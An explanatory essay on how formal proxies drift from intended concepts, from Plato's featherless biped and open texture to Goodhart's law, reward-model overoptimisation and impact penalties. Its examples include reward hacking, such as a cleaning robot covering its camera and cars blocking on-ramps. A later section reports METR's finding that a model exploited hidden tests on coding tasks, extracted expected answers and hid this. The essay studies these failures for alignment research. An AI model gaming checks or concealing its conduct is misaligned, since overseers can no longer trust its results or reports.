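# How formal definitions of concepts fail in extreme situations, and how AI systems might follow the intended concept instead

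## Concepts, formal definitions and unusual cases

To get a machine or an official to apply a concept, people usually write a definition that somebody can check, such as a formula, a score or a list of conditions. Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems rely on such definitions all the time, because they cannot give a system the concept of "a clean room" or "not too much power" directly. Instead, they write a formula whose value rises when the room looks clean or falls when the system gains abilities, and the system searches for behaviour that scores well. The formula mostly matches the concept in the situations its designers had in mind. In very different situations it can fail to match, and a system that follows it may then do something nobody wanted. Some AI safety researchers try to write better formulas, while Stuart Armstrong and his collaborators want systems that extend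 the concept itself to new situations, a skill they call concept extrapolation.

The problem is older than computers. Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum* (R. D. Hicks's 1925 edition), reports that Plato defined man as a two-footed animal without feathers, and that people applauded. The philosopher Diogenes of Sinope then plucked a fowl, brought it into the lecture room and said, "Here is Plato's man." Somebody then added "having broad nails" to the definition. *A Joke in Diogenes Laertius* (2007), a blog post about the passage, traces the original definition to Plato's dialogue *Statesman*.

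The intended concept is what Plato's listeners meant by "man", including how they would classify animals they had not yet thought about. "Featherless biped" is a formal proxy, an explicit test used in place of that concept. Until Diogenes brought in a plucked chicken, the two seemed to agree on every animal in Greece. The people in the room didn't need a better definition to see that the chicken was not a man, because they already had the concept and could use it to correct the formula. The example is simple enough that people now try it on language models.

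Adding "with broad nails" to Plato's definition of a human as a featherless biped excludes the plucked chicken, but the definition still wrongly excludes a man who has lost a leg. A defender of Plato could sensibly reply that "biped" means an animal of a two-footed kind, even if an individual has lost a foot. If "featherless" is read the same way, the plucked chicken was never a counterexample, because it belongs to a feathered kind. But the defender is now interpreting the definition by its purpose instead of applying its words literally.

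Plato's audience assumed that a definition that fit every animal they knew would fit all animals. But many different rules can fit the same known animals. Three yes-or-no features (two legs, feathers, broad nails) give eight possible combinations. If people have met only humans (two legs, no feathers, broad nails), birds (two legs, feathers, no broad nails) and horses (none of the three), a rule that sorts these correctly can still class each of the other five combinations as human or not, so 2⁵ = 32 different rules fit everything observed. The plucked chicken has one of those five combinations, and half of the 32 rules class it as human. Observing more horses would not eliminate any of these rules. Choosing between them requires something besides the observed cases, such as a preference for simple rules or knowledge of what people use the word for. Simplicity alone is a poor guide here,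 since "featherless biped" is about as simple as a rule can be.

### Words that have no answer ready

In the lecture room example, the concept was clear and only the definition failed. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that concepts themselves can leave cases undecided. He called this property "open texture" in *Verifiability* (1968), an essay that first appeared in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, say that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor any other fact determines whether the word applies.

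Waismann imagines that someone goes next door, sees a cat, strokes it and hears it purr. Later the creature grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. How speakers have used the word "cat" does not settle whether it is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. Waismann made the same point about a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but also emits a kind of radiation no one has seen before. He was arguing against verificationism, the theory that the meaning of a sentence is the method of checking it. If nobody can list in advance everything that would bear on "there is a cat next door", nobody can check the sentence conclusively. According to Margalit's *Open Texture*, we cannot make such a list because we cannot envisage every situation in which we might have to apply the word.

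Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague because speakers waver over them in everyday use, and a stipulation can fix that. Shapiro and Roberts, for example, suggest agreeing to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. This works because people already know which cases are in doubt. They cannot foresee every doubt that might arise about what counts as "gold", so they cannot settle them all in advance. Mathematical concepts are an exception. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2022) explains that for Waismann a concept such as "natural number" is closed, because its definition fixes what falls under it even where nobody can finish checking a claim about all numbers. A formula used as a proxy may therefore be closed as mathematics while the everyday word it replaces stays open.

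Waismann's account conflicts with a view that goes back to Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, on which "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of ordinary gold, which chemists now identify by its atomic number. Scientists would then discover whether the radiating substance is gold, and the concept would have no gap. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they note that people also sort things for purposes other than science. For example, a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025) also objects that Waismann does not properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. This distinction matters in practice because more investigation will help if an answer exists that people don't know, but if their use of the word never fixed an answer, they have to make a decision,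 which investigation can only inform.

### The rule against vehicles in the park

Lawyers face such decisions daily. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart held that a general word has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases that share some features with the standard case but not others. The facts do not determine how to classify these cases, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding.

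Judges cannot rely on past cases alone to settle unusual ones. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), a set of course notes, gives an argument that Hart's critics might make. Suppose that every vehicle in the earlier cases normally ran on land, had four wheels and could carry a person, and that judges turn those features into the test. The test fits all the precedents, just as Plato's definition of a human separated humans from the other animals, but it would allow helicopters to land in the park and keep wheelchairs out.

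Lon Fuller, in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), also challenged the core cases, where a rule's words seem to apply clearly. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet Fuller doubted that a rule against vehicles in the park should keep it out. In his view, easy cases are easy only because everyone can see what the rule is for, whether that is quiet or the safety of people out walking. He also considered a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man dozes upright at three in the morning while he waits for a delayed train. Another has settled down with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who fines the second man and frees the first is unfaithful to the law, since both rulings go against the literal test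 of whether the man was asleep.

Fuller's examples seem clearly to favour following a rule's purpose. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, raises the underlying issue of how much formality is wanted in a given legal system. A town might reasonably want its park wardens to turn the truck away and leave exceptions to the council, since wardens who each reason about purposes will reach different results. A formal proxy for an AI system has the same attraction, because an outsider can check whether the system followed it.

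Hart later borrowed the phrase "open texture" for law and credited Waismann, but Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that the two men were describing different things. Their examples support this, since Hart's roller skates are a familiar borderline case that a careful drafter can add to the rule by name, while no drafter would have thought of Waismann's giant cat.

### Three ways for a formula and a concept to part

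When the answer from a formula looks wrong, or no answer looks right, the remedy depends on what has happened to the concept.

The formula was wrong about the chicken, and people agreed on the right answer. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar case with higher stakes. According to the paper, people before the twentieth century defined death as the stopping of the heart, which was easy to check and occurred together with the other signs of death, such as permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. A police AI that used this definition today would arrest heart-transplant surgeons for killing their patients, even though the patients soon recover and nobody doubts that they are alive. There is a fact about what people mean by death in this case, and an AI system could in principle learn it.

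If Waismann was right about his cat example, there is no fact about whether people's existing concept of a cat includes the giant creature. An AI system that asks people whether it is a cat will get new decisions, possibly conflicting ones, and should not treat them as evidence of what people meant all along. A system that settles the question itself makes the decision for them.

The concept "mother" has split into several concepts. Shapiro and Roberts quote the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who says speakers used to take for granted that the same woman produces the ovum, carries the foetus and rears the child. Technology can now separate these roles, and Blackburn thinks it fruitless to ask which woman is the real mother. Shapiro and Roberts say a community can decide the new cases one way or the other, let the word take on more than one sense, or coin new terms such as "biological mother"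 and "gestational mother". Death has also split into clinical death (the old test of the heart) and brain death. Anyone following an instruction that uses the old word now has to choose which of the newer concepts it refers to, and the right choice can differ from task to task. A doctor who asks about the mother's inherited diseases means the woman who produced the ovum, while a school that needs the mother's signature means the woman bringing up the child.

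People can disagree about which of these situations they are in. When it is unclear whether a substance is gold, someone who follows Putnam thinks there is a fact to discover, while someone who follows Waismann thinks people have to decide.

### Reward, policy and value

The formulas AI researchers propose for concepts such as "power" mostly use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns to collect a numerical score. For example, the system might be a cleaning robot in a room with two dirty patches on the floor and a camera on the ceiling.

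A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. In this example, it consists of how many patches are dirty and whether anything covers the lens. An action is something the robot can do in one step, such as sweeping one patch, covering the lens or waiting. A reward function gives every state a number. The designers choose 1 for states where the camera picture shows no dirt and 0 for all others. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "sweep while there is dirt, then wait". The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by 0.9 to the power *t*.

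The value of a state *s* for a goal is the discounted total that the best policy π can expect to collect from there, where the reward function *R* expresses the goal:

$$V_R(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t)\right],\qquad s_0=s$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over chance events, but this room has none. Suppose first that the robot cannot reach the lens, and that a clean floor stays clean. A clean room then has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. A room with one dirty patch gives no reward now and is clean one step later, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. A room with two dirty patches has a value of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

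If the robot can reach the lens, then from a state with two dirty patches it can cover the camera in a single step. The picture never shows dirt again, and the robot earns a total of 9. Sweeping still earns 8.1, so the best policy under this reward function is to cover the lens and wait. That policy earns 0 under a second reward function, which gives a reward of 1 only when the floor is actually clean. The two functions give different rewards only when the lens is covered and the floor is dirty, so designers who ran all their tests with the lens uncovered would never have seen a difference.

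Problems with concepts can remain even when the reward function is learned from people instead of written by hand. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), which uses rewards as a proxy for human values, considers a program that watches a person move through a grid maze and infers which goal they prefer. The maze contains notches, which people understand differently. If the better goal can only be reached by using a notch, a person who ignores notches will walk to the other goal. A program that does not account for how the person understands notches may infer that they prefer the goal they walked to.

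### Armstrong's claim about power

An agent that could do well at many different goals from its current situation has a good deal of power in the ordinary sense, so how well it could do at those goals is a rough measure of its power. Attainable utility preservation builds on this idea by penalizing changes in how well the agent could do at them. In 2022 Armstrong wrote that he had managed, with some difficulty, to construct a situation in which the penalty failed to restrain an agent that worked through a second agent. He inferred that the formal definition of power and the intuitive concept overlap in typical environments but differ in extreme ones. He concluded that we need an AI that can extend the concept of power to such cases instead of applying the formula.

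The diagnosis describes the same failure as the chicken story, but with a more careful formula. An extreme case need not be exotic. A plucked chicken is an ordinary sight in a kitchen, and was extreme only compared with the animals Plato's audience had considered. The proposed remedy further assumes that "power" still has a meaning to extend once the formula has failed. That seems safe when an agent gets round a limit by having a helper act for it, since most people would say at once that the limit had not held. It is less safe for concepts that people have never settled, such as "liberty", which Armstrong thinks may have no unambiguous extension.

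## Why optimisation finds the cases where the formula is wrong

The cleaning robot covered the lens because that scored higher than sweeping, not because it was looking for odd situations. A search procedure ranks options by their score, so options that the formula overrates move up the ranking and are common near the top. People who only use a definition meet cases as they arise. Plato's listeners might have sorted animals for years without seeing a plucked fowl, but a supplier paid a drachma for every featherless biped would have had a reason to pluck fowls from the start.

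This pattern is called Goodhart's law. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody relies on them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularising the version most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording doesn't specify how much damage to expect, which can range from a slightly disappointing gain to a disaster.

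### Four ways for a measure to fail

Suppose a basketball coach picks players by height. Taller people play better on average, but the tallest applicant is usually not the best player. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call this regressional Goodhart. They explain that selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. They regard this as unavoidable because every inexact measure differs from the goal.

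In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases so different from the familiar ones that the usual relation between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.

The coach might also issue platform shoes, which raise everyone's measured height without improving their play. This is causal Goodhart, where somebody changes the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters pupils' marks. Applicants who learn the coach's rule may also lie about their height. This is adversarial Goodhart, where other people exploit the measure for their own ends. In the standard story, which may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect the money.

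A formula that stands in for a concept can fail in all of these ways, but the plucked chicken is an example of extremal Goodhart. The formula matches the concept in every case anyone has checked, but fails to match it in some other case. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, relates the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation. It adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. The variants often occur together. A robot that covers the lens changes the measure without changing the floor, which is a causal failure, and it also enters a state where the designers never tested their formula.

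### Errors that behave like noise

Let V be the true value of an option, X the error in the proxy, and U = V + X the proxy score. Suppose first that V and X are independent and that both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. An option turns up with a score of *t*. Since V and X have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, neither has a better claim to the score than the other, so on average each accounts for half of it:

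$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=t]=\frac{t}{2}$$

The proxy overstates the option's value by a factor of two, but a higher score still means a better option. Someone who draws 1,000 options and takes the one with the highest proxy score gets a score of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3. If they had known V exactly, they would have got about 3.2. With a million options, the one with the highest proxy score has a true value of about 3.4, so the extra search leads to a better choice.

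*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the rule for cases where the true value V and the error X have unequal variances. The share of any increase in the proxy score that is real equals the variance of V divided by the sum of the two variances. If the error has nine times the variance of the true value, a tenth of each increase is real.

Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign. They look only at options whose score exceeds a threshold *m* and let *m* rise. With standard normal variables, the correlation between score and true value among these options shrinks roughly as √2/*m*, so at a threshold of 10 it is about 0.14. The expected true value of these options keeps growing, even though the proxy would look nearly useless to an analyst who saw only them. They extend the result to normal errors that depend on the goal, provided that the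 goal varies more than the error does. When two quantities are jointly normal, the expected value of one is a linear function of the other, so a slope measured in ordinary cases also holds in extreme ones.

### Errors with a heavy tail

The outcome changes if very large errors are more common. Suppose the error X exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*² for every *x* above 1. Then one option in a hundred has an error above 10, and one in ten thousand has an error above 100. A standard normal error exceeds 10 less than once in 10²³ draws. The table gives the expected true value of the options selected by proxy score, with V standard normal throughout.

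| Options kept | Normal error | Error with tail 1/x² |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| Top 1 in 6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Top 1 in 100 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 2.8 | 0.02 |

Mild selection works almost as well in the right-hand column as in the middle one. But under strict selection, nearly every item that gets through does so because of an enormous error, and its true value is close to that of an item picked at random.

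Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this happens for a wide class of errors. Their theorem assumes that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean. X must be subexponential, which means that when the sum of two independent draws is very large, one huge draw is almost always responsible. The tail of V must also be clearly lighter than that of X: for some power *p* above 1, the ratio *t*ᵖ · Pr(V > *t*) / Pr(X > *t*) has to fall to zero. Then

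$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid X+V\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V]$$

so unlimited optimisation of the proxy does no better than picking at random. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for that, since the system wastes its effort without making things worse than average.

Optimisation does real harm only when the errors are largest where the goal is lowest. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where the goal is never negative and averages 1, and large errors mostly accompany small values of the goal. The error can have the same 1/*x*² tail as in the table. Among options that score above 100, the goal averages about 0.0001. They call this the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses "strong" more loosely, for any case where score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. The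 right-hand column of the table already shows that pattern, because stricter selection lowers the true value.

### Staying close to the starting model

Developers of language models know that their proxies are imperfect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the language model to earn a higher score from the reward model. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the new probabilities P with the old ones Q:

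$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Picking the better of two random responses moves a model by about 0.19 nats.

Keeping a model near its starting point is meant to keep its responses similar to those the reward model learned from. Kwa and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence cannot guarantee this when scores are heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed starting distribution, any target score and any KL limit above zero, some new distribution meets the target within the limit.

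Suppose the probability that the error exceeds *x* is 1/*x*², so that the starting model produces an error above 1,000 once in a million responses. If a new model does so once in a hundred responses, its average score is about 20 higher, because such errors average 2,000. Its KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.08 nats, less than half that of picking the higher-scoring of two responses. If the new model instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses, the gain is still about 20, but the divergence falls to 0.00015 nats. The typical response does not improve in either case.

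Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find these low-KL policies, and that they cannot exist if the reward function is bounded or light-tailed. They add that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises the expected true value without limit.

They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. Both models scored 30,000 random token sequences, and the larger one also scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except for an ambiguous result when the larger model scored random text. A search for sequences with extremely high scores found little. A model that used the best of them one time in a hundred would have moved more than 13 nats for a gain of less than 0.03. This is good news for those two models,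 although nobody can search all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

The reassurance depends on the error being independent of the true value, a condition that Kwa and colleagues themselves think fails in practice. They describe a proxy that is exactly right when the true value is outside the range from −1 to 1. Inside that range, the proxy has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The error has light tails and averages zero at every true value, but almost all the very high scores still come from the mediocre options inside the range, because only those have errors. The expected true value therefore never rises above 1, however strong the selection.

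### A relation that changes out of range

A proxy can also fail without any noise. Let the proxy be *x*, and let the true value be *x* up to 10 and 20 − *x* beyond that. Designers who collect data between 0 and 8 find a perfect fit, and more data from that range would not reveal the error. A system that can raise *x* only to 8 achieves a true value of 8, and one that can raise it to 10 achieves the maximum of 10. If the system raises *x* to 20, the true value falls back to zero, and at 100 it is −80.

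In the noisy case, a cautious user could correct the score by halving it. Halving does not help here, because the option that scored 100 still ranks first and the system still chooses it. Many functions fit the data, just as 32 rules fit every animal Plato's listeners knew, and the search selects whichever option scores highest on the function the designers chose. Armstrong therefore treats Goodhart failures as failures of generalisation.

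Manheim and Garrabrant would class this example as a change of regime, as when a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. They distinguish this from model insufficiency, where one relation holds throughout but the designers have simplified it. Suppose the true value were *x* − *x*³/5,000. At *x* = 8 it would fall short of the proxy by only 0.1, but at *x* = 100 it would be −100. Designers could detect that bend with precise enough measurements between 0 and 8, but no measurement in that range could reveal a turn at 10. To learn about the turn, they would need another kind of knowledge, such as an understanding of what *x* is for.

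Goodhart failures of this sort start from a faulty score. They differ from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal even though the score was right in training, as agents did in the video game CoinRun.

### Overoptimised reward models

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how far a language model can optimise a reward model's score before the results get worse. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They optimised against each proxy in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* responses and the one with the highest proxy score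 is selected.

Under both methods the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to climb. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The researchers fitted the best-of-*n* formula to data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

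The formulas can also be used to estimate how much optimisation is too much. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Because the KL divergence of best-of-*n* sampling grows only with the logarithm of *n*, a curve that peaked at 1,000 samples would return to zero only at about 50 billion, if the formula held that far. Reinforcement learning loses its gain much sooner. Its curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, and Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grows in proportion to the steps. A run that continued for about three times as long as it should would therefore produce a model no better than the starting one.

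Random error alone cannot explain the fall, because with independent normal errors the gold reward would have kept rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues expect that the main cause was extremal Goodhart. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length, and optimisation then produces answers longer than any in that data. The researchers had seen such overlong answers in other experiments.

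Larger reward models and more data gave better results, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A KL penalty worked like stopping early, since the gold reward at a given distance from the starting model was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues note that this finding may depend on their training settings. A more basic limitation is that the experiment left out any gap between human labels and what people want, because the gold reward was a model's output.

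The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons. It measured the results by GPT-4's judgements and found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. Adding a correction for length to the training objective did not eliminate overoptimisation.

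More data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the average gain in true reward, Δ, over the starting model:

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread of true rewards across responses, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If *p* is 1, going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million raises the limit set by the data by only about 39 per cent. Beyond a KL divergence of roughly log(*p*M), the data provide no reliable basis for further optimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and report that it accounts for 97 to 99 per cent of the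 variation. Their theory treats the reward of each response as an independent normal draw, so it treats a response outside the data as average. It does not include regions like *x* above 10, where unfamiliar options are terrible.

### Proxies that correlate with the goal

Reward models are one kind of proxy, and people write others by hand. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the goal under some ordinary way of behaving, which they call the base policy. They therefore define a proxy as a reward function that correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that occur under the base policy. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

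In one of their examples, a few autonomous cars share a simulated motorway with human drivers. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. The optimised cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic moving freely and raised the average speed, but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the problem was not visible in the correlation under normal driving.

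Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies in five environments and compared the true rewards. The table gives medians over five runs, with the traffic and glucose rewards in thousands. The third column shows results with the better of their proposed penalties for departing from the base policy.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
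| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Glucose monitoring | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Unrestricted optimisation did worse than the base policy every time. However, earlier researchers had already studied several of the environments as examples of reward hacking, so they are not a random sample of proxies. In the RLHF row, a large reward model supplied the "true" reward. The researchers did not train on it directly because enough optimisation could hack it too.

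The penalty differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways. First, it compares how often each policy reaches a given state and takes a given action there, whereas the usual penalty compares only the choice of action in each state. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step was close to the base policy by the usual measure, but over time it took patients far outside the healthy range. Second, the penalty uses the χ² divergence, which penalises rare behaviour much more heavily. In the heavy-tail example above, the two new models had KL divergences of 0.08 and 0.00015 nats, but the χ² divergence is about 100 for both.

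With *r* for the correlation under the base policy, and each gain measured in standard deviations under that policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Suppose the proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward, and a policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If the policy's χ² divergence from the base policy is 1, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If the divergence is 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The theorem covers only policies that stay within the states and actions of the base policy. For example, when the base policy ranges from 0 to 8, the proxy *x* has a correlation of 1 with the true reward and the guarantee is as strong as it can be, but it does not apply at *x* = 100.

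### Cheating on software tests

Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported in June on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR's test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

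Scoring well on a task's automatic checks is a proxy for doing what the task asks. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* adds that the model tried to hide what it had done.

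METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated gives about 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Other evidence persuaded it that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

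The tests therefore failed as a measure of whether the model had done a task, and also as a measure of its ability. Yet METR's staff could recognise an exploit as cheating once they had found it, much as Plato's listeners could tell that a plucked chicken was not a human. The high rate of exploits may reflect greater skill at finding loopholes, more readiness to use them, or both, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions also affects the rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR writes that it did not change its conclusions as a result, but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

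### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Many proxies work well. Some are safe because the system cannot reach the cases where they fail, as when a robot has no way to touch the lens. Others have errors small enough that good options still score highest. Requiring a proxy to be safe under any amount of optimisation is too strict. Joar Skalse and colleagues found in 2022, as Laidlaw and colleagues recount, that only a rescaled copy of the true reward could meet that requirement. Designers instead need to know how much optimisation a given proxy can withstand.

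How often a system chooses a case where the formula is wrong depends on how rare those cases are and how thoroughly the system searches. Suppose one option in 10,000 is a loophole with the highest possible score. A system that picks the best of 100 random options chooses a loophole about 1 per cent of the time. With 10,000 options it does so 63 per cent of the time, and with 100,000 it almost always does. A designer who tested the first system could honestly report that the formula worked. A system that learns or reasons its way towards high scores can find the loophole without relying on chance, so counting the options it tries understates how thoroughly it searches.

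One response is to optimise less. A quantiliser, one of the alternatives that Laidlaw and colleagues list, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary options instead of taking the very best. If it picks from the top 1 per cent, no kind of option can become more than 100 times as likely as it would be in a random pick from all the ordinary options. A loophole that makes up one option in 10,000 is therefore chosen at most 1 per cent of the time, however high its score. In the heavy-tail table, choosing from the top sixth also did much better than choosing from the top ten-thousandth.

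Designers can also take fresh measurements as the system moves. If *x* rises from 8 to 12, anyone who checks the result will find a true value of 8 where the proxy gives 12. Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting new comparisons in *k* rounds should raise the final gold reward by an amount proportional to log *k*, assuming that their constants stay the same from round to round. Remeasuring works only if the system moves in small steps, rather than going from 8 to 100 at once, and people can recognise a bad result in time to reverse it.

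A restrained policy misses some of the possible gains when the best options are themselves unusual. In the pandemic simulator, the penalised policy improved on the base policy by only about a sixth as much as a policy trained on the true reward did. In traffic control and glucose monitoring, it achieved around 85 per cent of that improvement.

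## Penalties that stand for low impact or limited power

The penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues tested keeps an agent close to ordinary behaviour. Some researchers would rather let an agent do unusual things, as long as it changes little apart from its task. They worry about side effects, which are changes that the designers left out of the reward function, such as paint that a factory robot spills while assembling widgets. Because nobody can list every side effect in advance, these researchers look for a general formula for "changing too much" and subtract its value from the agent's reward. Such an impact penalty is itself a formal proxy for the concept of low impact or limited power.

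### Comparing worlds with and without the AI

A weak AI that has the goal of curing a woman's cancer looks for compounds that attack tumour cells. A very powerful one could also meet the goal by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, note that designers usually respond by adding conditions (don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone), and that the list has to grow as the AI becomes more powerful. They propose a different overall utility:

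$$U=u-\mu R$$

Here *u* rewards the task, *R* measures impact and μ is the weight given to impact. Armstrong and Levinstein cap *u* at a level the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, so that doing the task extremely well cannot make up for an enormous impact.

Measuring impact requires a baseline, a state of the world to compare with. In one proposal, the baseline is the world in which nobody managed to turn the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, the "on" signal would travel along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

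The two worlds will differ whatever the AI does, because a running computer moves atoms around and chaotic processes such as the weather amplify small differences. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter. He votes for Alice partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice narrowly wins. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count this as high impact, since many small events could have swung such a close vote. They count only changes that the AI could have predicted. Victoria Krakovna, who designed a later impact penalty, has pointed out that an agent that isn't penalized for unpredictable effects may cause them on purpose.

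To separate important changes from the movement of atoms, Armstrong and Levinstein describe each world by a long list of variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They want millions or billions of these, in the hope that no AI could take over the world without disturbing some of them. If *V* is one complete set of values and *X* is the event that the AI is on, one version of the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any *V*:

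$$R=\max_{V}\left|P(V\mid X)-P(V\mid \neg X)\right|$$

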